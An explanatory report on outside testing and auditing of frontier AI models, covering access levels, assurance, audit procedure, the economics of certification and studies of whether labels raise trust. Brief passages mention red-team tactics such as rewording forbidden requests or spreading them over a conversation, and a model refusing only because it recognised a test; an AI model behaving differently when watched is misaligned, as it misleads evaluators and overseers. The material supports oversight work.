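# Third-party testing and auditing of generative AI systems alongside developers' own evaluations

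## What outside testing and auditing of AI models involve

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images or computer code in response to a request. Their developers test them before release, and much of what the public knows about a new model's abilities and risks comes from these tests. In a third-party assessment, an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer examines the model or the company behind it. These assessments range from a few days of test questions to a formal audit of a company's records and decisions. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

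A frontier developer typically tests a model in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of such companies. Its staff first measure the model's capabilities, such as whether it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold the company has set, they add safeguards and test those too. Some of this work is adversarial, with testers acting as attackers who reword a forbidden request, or spread it over a long conversation, until the model complies. The company then summarises the results in a system card, a public document on the model's properties and risks.

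Readers of the card have to take much of it on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Test conditions can change a score considerably. In an example from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, raised the amount of text a model could process in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million, so a reader who saw only the score at 10 million would underrate the model.

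### From a test to an audit

If a company states in its system card that its new model refuses requests for help with making a biological weapon, an outside team could test the claim by sending several hundred such requests, some blunt and some disguised as coursework or fiction, and counting the refusals. The count is stronger evidence if the team tried hard to get around the safeguards. OpenAI recommends using the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount on a stated budget, because a weaker one supports only the narrower claim that the model resists simple prompting. Refusals also don't show how much help the model could give if its safeguards failed. To measure that, testers need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones.

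Verification is narrower and means confirming that a specific statement is true, for instance that the company obtained the refusal rate it published, or that it tested the version customers now use. Researchers and companies define "evaluation" and "assessment" differently. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a model or a company, and "assessment" for evaluation, verification or both. OpenAI uses "evaluation" for a single test and "assessment" for the broader judgement based on tests, documents and interviews.

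An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. For the refusal claim, the criterion might be the company's own safety policy. The auditor would run or repeat the tests, and would also check whether the filters present during testing are switched on in the live product, read the record of who approved the release and on what evidence, and interview the staff involved. The auditor would also have to ask about other versions of the model. Developers keep previews for partners, variants for particular customers and internal builds with wider permissions, so a correct finding about the main product may not hold for the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call extending the finding in this way an abstraction error, and it is their main reason for wanting auditors to examine companies as well as models.

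In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough. A company with a weak framework could easily pass a compliance review, so the choice of criteria matters as much as the thoroughness of the work. They prefer "review" for voluntary checks because "audit" usually implies a more formal process and a higher degree of confidence.

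### Inside and outside the company

In a first-party check, a developer tests its own model. In a second-party check, a customer tests it, such as a hospital group trying out a model before buying it. A third party is neither the developer nor a customer, but it is not necessarily independent. Independence means having no financial, personal or political ties that could sway the conclusion. A rival developer is a third party with a commercial interest, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems. A small non-profit that hopes for early access to the next model is not fully independent either.

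Internal audit falls between outside testing and a developer's own evaluations. An internal audit department examines how its company governs itself and controls its risks, and it reports directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work it inspects. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces the discipline to the 1930s and notes that it is now standard in listed companies and financial firms. In an AI developer, such a department could check the refusal tests, the access controls on unreleased models, and the procedure for stopping a release. By design, it has unrestricted access to internal information, which few outsiders will ever get.

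An external auditor, by contrast, comes from a separate organisation and reports a conclusion that people outside the company can rely on. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. The boundary can blur because some companies hire an outside firm to do their internal auditing, and that firm's staff then work for the board.

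### Access and assurance

With black-box access, an assessor can send a model inputs and see its outputs, much as an ordinary user does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words or the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering (its chain of thought). White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to things around the model: training data, source code, logs, internal documents and helpful-only versions.

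In the refusal example, black-box testing is enough to find a disguised request that the model answers. Chain-of-thought access could show that the model refused because it recognised a test, which would make the refusal much less reassuring. An assessor who can retrain the model can also find out how easily retraining removes the refusals. According to the Frontier Model Forum, training a model to behave well often changes it only shallowly and leaves the harmful capability accessible.

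Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access as of January 2026. A few evaluators have had more. OpenAI reports that METR and Apollo Research have used its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. How much access evaluators should get is disputed. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", to protect security and trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to satisfy a sceptic, with secure rooms, monitored devices and confidentiality duties to limit the risk of leaks.

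Assurance is how much confidence an audit's conclusion gives the people who rely on it. Auditors in other industries distinguish two levels. Limited assurance means that the auditor looked for glaring problems and found none, while relying heavily on the company's own statements. A limited-assurance conclusion about the refusal claim might read, "in three weeks of testing we found no reliable way past the safeguards". Reasonable assurance requires enough direct evidence to support a positive statement. For example, the auditor might have reproduced the company's tests, matched the tested version to the live one and confirmed that staff followed the release rules. Neither level is a guarantee, and an auditor may miss deliberate deception at either one. Brundage and colleagues expand the two levels into four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 (limited) to AAL-4 (very high).

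### One engagement, step by step

The company and the assessor first agree on the scope of the engagement. For the refusal claim, they would settle which version of the model to examine, which kinds of dangerous request to try, which safeguards to leave on and when to finish. The company may have the most influence at this stage, because a narrow scope can leave out the riskiest version without anyone stating anything false. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope as they learn more.

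The developer and the assessor then sign a contract, which is usually confidential, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's agreements. Assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement, and "confidential information" includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself. They may publish research only after OpenAI has reviewed it and approved it in writing. OpenAI says it reviews the research for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but it can withhold approval. It also offers to pay its assessors, some of whom decline, and states that no payment depends on the result.

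The company then gives evaluators access to its systems, on a timetable it largely controls. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. They also report that evaluators have faced tight query limits and that model updates have invalidated earlier results. Any of these problems can weaken a test, even if the company has no bad intent. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should infer that the withheld information is unfavorable, as auditors in other fields do.

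The company should have as little influence as possible during the tests. If its staff can watch, or later train the model on the questions, a good score on the next round means little. Company influence is harder to limit in interviews. Employees may censor themselves in front of an outsider, though Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which staff told reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior management.

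Once the assessor has a draft, the company can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. METR (2025) describes such an exchange in its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, a written argument about how much danger the company's models pose. Anthropic shared drafts and provided further non-public evidence in writing and orally, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. For a later report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of the reviewers' questions. These exchanges catch mistakes, but they also let a company argue for a softer conclusion, which is why Brundage and colleagues want the final record to include the company's objections and the auditor's replies.

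Reports are redacted because some details would help attackers or competitors. Readers cannot judge the redacted material, but an assessor who has seen the full text can judge it for them. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and the reasons Anthropic gave for them. For the later exercise with four developers, METR stated that no redacted material had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

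Brundage and colleagues say the published version of an audit report should cover the scope and anything left out of it, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The board would receive the full report, and the public could receive a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for such facts, including the type of access, and finds that most existing regulations and frameworks lack guidance on rigorous reporting. Without agreed rules, a company can still affect when a report appears and how much of it is made public.

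Follow-up matters because companies change both their models and their claims. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI systems that automate research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It also explained the differences and promised a further update if the final text affected its opinion. For a live product, a new tool or a relaxed filter can make even an updated review out of date within days or weeks.

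### The assessors, and why they work alongside insiders

Non-profit evaluators such as METR do much of the work that involves unreleased models. Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release. Ten governments and regional bodies, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). The network has issued best-practice guidance on evaluation and considers third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. Governments have authority, but most struggle to hire and keep enough specialists.

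Among commercial firms, Irregular tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break safeguards. Homewood and colleagues also consider accountancy, consulting, security and law firms for reviews of a whole company, and their most thorough version pairs a Big Four accountancy firm with experts on particular risks. Academics often work with only public access. They don't need a developer's permission to publish, but they see only the released product, and some fear they will lose their accounts or face legal threats if they probe it for dangerous behaviour.

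None of these groups proposes to take over the developer's own testing. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal work. Its members have an interest in that view, but Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for evaluators and universities, agree. Developers know how they built the system and have computing power that few others can match. Hardly anyone else had the infrastructure to estimate the worst that someone could do by retraining OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, so OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method.

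A developer's own testers may share one another's blind spots, and they work under pressure to release on time. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop reported by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside testers can bring independence, and often knowledge of biology or computer security that a developer lacks in-house.

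Outside experts can contribute to a test without independently checking its results. The Frontier Model Forum's definition of third-party assessment includes work that confirms a developer's results, work that challenges them by other methods, and work that adds expertise or staff to internal testing. A biologist who helps a company write questions about weapons may greatly improve the test, but the company still grades it. When a developer's system card mentions outside experts, readers therefore need to know whether those experts checked the developer's conclusions or helped produce them.

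## The theoretical case for an impartial outsider

A frontier developer knows how it trained its model, which tests it ran and which results it left out of the system card. A bank that wants to use the model knows very little of this. The argument for an outside check starts from that difference and has four steps:

1. The developer knows more about the model's flaws than the user does.
2. The developer gains if the user believes that the model is safe.
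3. A company in this position has a reason to announce good results whether or not the model deserves them, so the announcement should change a rational user's opinion very little.
4. An outsider who gains nothing from a favourable verdict has no such reason, so the outsider's verdict is stronger evidence.

The argument applies even to honest developers, because users cannot tell whether an honest or a dishonest company wrote a system card. There are also signs that the conflict of interest affects developers' behaviour. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, report that Google dismissed internal researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Brundage and colleagues add that release deadlines pressure safety teams to narrow their tests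 or approve a model early.

### Why careful developers may go unrewarded

Hidden quality can also damage a whole market, as Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"*, a founding paper in the economics of information. Suppose that used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and that each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. Every car should then be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average car is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

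A seller who offers good quality raises the average quality that buyers expect, so most of the reward goes to sellers as a group. An AI developer that spends six months strengthening its safeguards likewise bears the whole cost, while a careless rival can make similar claims for much less. If customers can't tell the two apart, they have no reason to pay the careful company more.

The market for AI models hasn't collapsed like Akerlof's market for used cars, because customers can judge much about a model for themselves, including its speed, its price and the quality of its code. Akerlof's argument applies to what they can't see, such as whether the safeguards would survive a skilled attack. An outside check that made this visible would give companies a reason to compete on it. In Albano and Lizzeri's model (*Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, 2001), a certifier increases the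 seller's incentive to provide quality, although the seller still provides less than it would if buyers could see everything.

Better-informed customers would not solve the whole problem, however. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer, so a customer who knew the exact risk might still choose the cheaper model. An audit can supply the facts about harms like these, but a regulator or a court has to give developers an incentive to prevent them.

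Akerlof also discusses guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies. A brand name works because disappointed customers can shop elsewhere. In their review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) point out that customers learn little from experience when they cannot trace a failure to a defect. Experience would also come too late if the first failure were a catastrophe.

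In theory, careful developers could solve the problem by publishing proof of their quality. Dranove and Jin describe a 1981 result by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, known as unraveling. If proof costs nothing, the best seller discloses its quality to stand out from the rest. The second-best seller then has the same reason to disclose, and so on, until only the worst seller stays silent. Buyers who understand this treat silence as a sign of low quality.

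Unraveling depends on conditions that frontier AI mostly fails to meet. Sellers must know the quality of their own products, but developers don't fully understand their models. Quality must also vary along a single scale, and safety has many dimensions. Buyers must notice silence and interpret it correctly, yet many users never open a system card. Above all, sellers' claims must be verifiable, and an outside checker is one way to make them so. Forcing companies to publish everything could discourage testing. Dranove and Jin note that a drug company that must disclose all its findings might run fewer studies of side effects. AI developers might respond the same way.

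### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a favourable verdict is worth. For a model that has passed a check, it reads:

P(flaw | pass) = P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ P(pass)

In this illustrative example, 200 of 1,000 new models (20%) have a serious flaw. Every checker raises a false alarm on 5% of the 800 sound models, or 40. A capable outsider catches 70% of the flaws and reports everything it finds. It fails 140 flawed models and passes the other 60, along with 760 sound ones. A model that passes therefore has about a 7% chance of a flaw (60 of 820), down from 20%.

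Now suppose the outsider suppresses half of all adverse findings, including false alarms, and issues a pass instead. Another 70 flawed models and 20 sound ones then pass, and the chance that a passing model is flawed rises to about 14%. The table gives the results for other checkers.

| Checker | Flaws caught | Adverse findings suppressed | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable outsider, reports everything | 70% | None | 7% |
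| Capable outsider, suppresses half | 70% | 50% | 14% |
| Insider with a strong conflict of interest | 90% | 90% | 19% |
| Impartial outsider with poor access | 20% | None | 17% |
| Insider's ability, outsider's candour | 90% | None | 3% |

The insider finds the most flaws, but users learn almost nothing from an insider's pass. A pass from an impartial outsider with poor access is only slightly more informative, because most flawed models pass that check too. A useful pass requires both impartiality and the ability to find flaws. This is the main theoretical reason to combine a developer's inside knowledge with an outsider's judgement, for instance by letting an auditor repeat the company's own tests and read its internal results.

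The insider publishes only 22 adverse findings, but they are still credible because 18 of them concern models with a real flaw. A reader of a system card should therefore take the flaws it reports seriously, even while discounting its favorable findings.

The ranking also depends on how many adverse findings insiders suppress. If the insider in the table hid only a fifth of them, the chance of a flaw after a pass would be just under 7%, slightly lower than after a pass from the capable outsider. The case for outside checks therefore depends partly on evidence about suppression, and it is weaker for a company with a strong record of publishing its failures. Users rarely know the suppression rate, though, and an outsider with good access could help them estimate it.

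*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders' choice between internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who are expensive but don't collude. The best contract may include external audits at random. The model also implies, awkwardly for regulators, that a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent.

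### Fresh eyes and shared blind spots

Even a developer with nothing to hide would miss some flaws. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. An outsider has less reason to defend earlier decisions and may bring expertise that the team lacks. An auditor who works with several developers can also recognise a weakness they have seen at another company. According to Brundage and colleagues, government institutes in the UK and the US have found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them.

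This benefit depends on the outsider making different mistakes from the developer. If each misses 30% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. If they miss the same flaws, the second check adds nothing. Separate teams can still make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a software engineering experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict.

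The problem may be worse when the auditor is itself an AI system, since it may run on the same model as the system it checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that if the mistakes of such auditors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them provide at most as much information as two independent auditors. They propose grading each audit on who controls the auditor, which AI components the auditor shares with the auditee, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit by a well-funded, independent auditor would still score poorly if it relied on logs that the developer could edit.

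### Shopping for a lenient auditor

An auditor stops being disinterested if the client chooses it and can take its business elsewhere. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models this problem for bond-rating agencies, which were typically paid only if the issuer accepted the rating. In the model, an agency examines an investment, forms an imperfect view of its quality and proposes a rating. The issuer can buy the rating, or reject it and keep it from investors. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others allow for the agency's incentives.

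Rating agencies in the model inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting and when the agencies would lose less if caught. Adding a second agency can make investors worse off, because it gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. By contrast, *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, while a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard. Frontier AI is probably closer to the ratings case, because developers can often keep an assessment private. OpenAI's contracts, for example, require assessors to get its written approval before publishing.

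Shopping for auditors can mislead users even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer can hire up to three outsiders who make independent errors, each like the capable one in the worked example, and publishes only the first pass it gets. About 66% of flawed models would get at least one pass. A user who saw only that pass should put the chance of a flaw at about 14%, the same as if a single auditor had suppressed half of its adverse findings.

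Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they learn the rating and that every rating become public. They acknowledge that an agency paid regardless of the rating it gives has less reason to investigate thoroughly. Taking the decision to seek certification away from the seller may not help either. Stahl and Strausz (2010), in *Who Should Pay for Certification?*, argue that the seller should initiate certification because the request itself signals quality. A developer could still request and pay for an audit while someone else chose the auditor. Researchers have tested this arrangement with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

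Reputation could also keep auditors honest, since nobody will pay for an opinion that nobody believes. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models when this is enough. In the model, a seller can bribe the certifier for a top grade. Buyers discover the true quality after using the product, and if they catch a false certificate, they never trust that certifier again. The certifier stays honest if its expected future profits are worth at least as much as the bribe. If it has no costs, charges the usual monopoly price and receives the full value of any bribe, it must value a dollar in the next period at 86 cents or more today. The threshold is higher when buyers catch fewer false certificates. A simple extension of the formula puts it at about 98 cents if they discover only one in ten.

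A false pass for an AI model may be hard to detect. Safeguards against weapons research could be weak for years before anyone exploits them, and investigators may be unable to trace the harm to the model. Even when a failure comes to light, as Enron's did, it can take a long time to tell whether the auditor made an honest mistake or was corrupt. Auditors may also care more about their reputation among clients than among the public. Dranove and Jin give the example of car emissions inspectors, who can attract business by being known for easy passes.

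Strausz argues that an outside certifier can be more trustworthy than the sellers because it serves many of them and so has more future business to lose. This argument fits frontier AI poorly because there are only a few developers, and some have far more at stake in their own reputations than a small evaluator has in its fees. An evaluator that depends on two or three companies for access could also lose much of its work by offending one of them.

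### Warranted trust

Trust in a model is warranted when a user's confidence matches the evidence. In the worked example, a user who hears that a model has passed the insider's check should be about 81% confident that it has no serious flaw. A user who treats that pass like one from the capable outsider will be 93% confident, about 12 points more than the evidence warrants. The mistake matters if it changes what people do. For example, a hospital might skip trials it would otherwise have run because the model had "passed an audit", and its patients would be worse off than if there had been no audit.

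A company can also use a narrow result to suggest a broad one. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, citing a test method from a civil liberties organisation. Accuracy did not resolve the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected its photographs.

Uncritical trust can make the checks worse. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, rating agencies inflate ratings more when more investors believe them. Disclosing an auditor's conflicts of interest to users does not reliably solve the problem. Dranove and Jin cite research in which people discounted biased advice too little after a disclosure, while the advisers could feel freer to exaggerate.

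A good audit should sometimes reduce trust. If the capable outsider fails a model, the chance of a serious flaw rises from 20% to about 78%, and users should become much more cautious. Brundage and colleagues accordingly aim for "well-calibrated trust". A survey showing that the public has more confidence in audited systems therefore cannot show on its own that the audits are good.

### Company-chosen, publicly appointed and government auditors

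*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), compares the typical strengths of different kinds of auditor. The table summarises their comparison, which describes ideal types.

| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | Subject to public scrutiny | Inflexible | Grows if the public cares about the issue | Legal mandates and security clearances |
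| Publicly appointed firm | Quality helps it win reappointment | Slow tendering | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
| Company-chosen firm | Leniency helps it win reappointment | Flexible | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
| Internal team | Serves private interests | Directly available | Knows the product | Internal access |

Public appointment addresses the weakness of company-chosen auditors, which is that they depend on the company they audit to keep the work. Other conflicts of interest can remain, since Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors also do consulting work. Public appointment also doesn't guarantee access, so Ghanem and Al-Bander give their top grade for control of the auditor only when someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable access rights.

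Government auditors can miss problems even when they are independent of the company. Raji and colleagues report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did not measure differences between demographic groups in its regular facial recognition tests before 2019. It therefore overlooked for years that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. They also report that the US Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks for medical devices that use AI. Aviation has strong public oversight, but Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

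Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, mostly in the US, to see when governments do the auditing themselves. Public bodies were more involved where failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. Public bodies are heavily involved in audits of aircraft safety and of cybersecurity at nuclear plants, while private firms do most of the checks on radio devices. The study describes how these regimes work but does not measure which work best.

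From this pattern, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive AI tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access to study risks to national security. They suggest that private firms could handle most audits of governance and security, and simpler black-box tests, under public supervision, and estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the US could need hundreds of public staff for this. Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations, with governments setting standards, accrediting auditors and punishing negligence. They doubt that most governments can keep pace with new models and do not want one institution to hold so much power over AI oversight.

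## Surveys and experiments on whether outside checks raise trust

In theory, users should trust a model more if it passes a check by a capable and impartial outsider. Researchers have studied this by asking people what would make them trust AI, and by showing them AI products with and without a certificate. The results suggest that people like outside checks and trust certified products more, but there is much less evidence that they can tell a rigorous check from a weak one.

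### What people say they want

The largest survey on the subject is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). In the survey, 74% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if "it is assured by an independent third party", one of eight possible safeguards they were asked about.

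The other seven safeguards all scored higher, between 82% and 86%. People most wanted the right to keep their data out of the system, followed closely by monitoring of its accuracy. Many respondents may not know what third-party assurance involves, and they may care more about a safeguard than about who verifies it. KPMG is an audit firm, so it has little commercial reason to favour this ranking.

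More Americans favor outside testing of AI systems than testing by the companies themselves. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall, 2025) reports a nationally representative survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US non-profit. When asked who should test the safety of AI systems before release, 72% of respondents chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose the companies themselves. These figures total more than 100%, so some respondents chose more than one tester.

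Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found even broader support among 1,690 US adults. In the survey, 89% supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results.

Government checks are popular too. In a poll described in the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1 Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, supporters of a White House proposal to evaluate AI before release outnumbered opponents by about 20 to 1. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 73% favoured mandatory safety measures combined with approval by a government board. But fewer than half of Gallup's respondents chose the government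 as a tester. People seem to approve of most checks pollsters describe to them, so strong support for one check does not show that they prefer it to another.

Respondents also did not have to accept a higher price or a later release in return for an audit. The questions described the assessor as independent, but the independence of real assessors is often in doubt. People who say an audit would make them more willing to trust AI are predicting their own reaction, perhaps to something they have never seen.

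The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that the strongest predictor of trust in AI was a combination of belief in current safeguards and confidence in the institutions that develop and use AI. But they measured trust and its predictors in the same survey, so the correlation doesn't settle whether outside checks raise trust. People who already trust AI may view the rules more favorably.

### Experiments with certification labels

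Experiments can show whether a certificate itself changes people's ratings. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed a sample of 302 people in Switzerland, representative of the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI, and also rated how willing they would be to use it.

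The participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate for digital services. A company that wants the label undergoes an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants rated the same two AI systems again, imagining that each had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8 points for high-stakes uses and 5 points for low-stakes ones. Scharowski and colleagues class these effects as small to medium. Participants still trusted labelled AI for high-stakes decisions less than unlabelled AI for low-stakes ones.

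The design probably exaggerates the effect. All participants rated the systems twice and answered questions about the label in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. No comparison group gave a second rating without the label. The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the study, though the researchers report that they worked independently.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first two problems by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. In the first experiment, 128 people, mostly in Germany, imagined applying for a job through a fictional AI system called MyJob. Those who saw a certificate rated both the system's competence and their intention to use it about one point higher on a seven-point scale. A second experiment with 232 people found effects of roughly two points. A third experiment deserves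 more weight because its sample of 846 people was designed to represent the UK population, whereas the first two recruited through social media and personal contacts.

Each participant in the third experiment rated two fictional systems. System A carried a certificate for half of the participants but not for the control group. System B was uncertified for everyone. The table shows the average ratings.

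| Rating (1 to 7) | System A, label group | System A, control group | System B, label group | System B, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Trust in good intentions | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The certificate raised trust in System A's competence by 0.79 points, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and intention to use the system by 0.64 points. These are substantial effects for a logo and a short explanation. However, participants read that each uncertified system had not received a label. Real products rarely carry such a notice, so the gap between a certified product and an ordinary one may be smaller.

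The label group also trusted System B's competence less than the control group did and was less inclined to use it. A certificate for one product might harm uncertified rivals, including those from careful developers still waiting for an audit. This finding needs replication. Almeida and colleagues randomised the order of the two systems and report that order made no significant difference, which is puzzling if the drop came from having already seen a certified product.

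The two studies' results differ on whether the label's effect depends on the stakes. In the Swiss survey, the label had a larger effect for high-stakes uses, where trust started lower and so had more room to rise. The British experiment compared hiring and university admissions with music and television recommendations and found no significant difference in the label's effect. Almeida and colleagues suggest that people may read a certificate as a general sign of credibility and assume that the certifier has already considered the risks.

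### Does the certifier's identity matter?

Most people say that outside checks raise trust. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a certification label for AI, 49% of participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. In separate interviews with 12 people, participants stressed that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they certify.

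Preferences are less uniform in the interviews in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025). One interviewee wanted a central authority so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Others were open to companies certifying themselves, and one said, "The main thing is that the end result is correct."

Neither label experiment varied the certifier. The Swiss participants all saw the same foundation's label, and the British participants who saw a certificate all read that a specialised foundation had awarded it. The results therefore cannot show whether a government certificate raises trust more than one from a non-profit, or whether people would trust a certificate less if the developer had paid for it.

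Outside checks may raise trust more in some countries than in others. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, at least half of respondents in the US, Japan and Italy had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest, while most people in Norway, Singapore and India had at least moderate confidence. Universities and research institutions inspired more confidence than governments in both rich and emerging economies. The question was about developing and using AI, however, so people might judge the same institutions differently as auditors.

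### When the seal marks the worse product

The products in the label experiments were imaginary, so nobody could test whether the certified ones were better. In the 2000s, many real websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which certified them for a fee. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) gives reason for caution about such seals. It compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the web's most popular.

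Edelman's measure of trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, a firm that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a different email address in each online form and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, or 5.4%, against 2.5% of uncertified sites. The seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these rates should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The pattern remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity. It also held among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

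Economists call it adverse selection when the sellers with the most to hide are the keenest to get certified. TRUSTe made certification easy for such sellers by relying largely on sites' descriptions of their own practices. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

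None of the 28 sites with TRUSTe's seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings. By January 2006, 1,554 sites had the seal, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy. Edelman suggests that people who were slow to notice the change kept trusting the seal because of the companies that had displayed it first. Seals appeared to influence customers. Edelman cites research on price-comparison websites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing business.

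TRUSTe objected to the comparison, arguing that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, while an accreditation programme would err the other way. It also said that one of four bad examples Edelman had named was never certified and had appeared on its customer list through a database error. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

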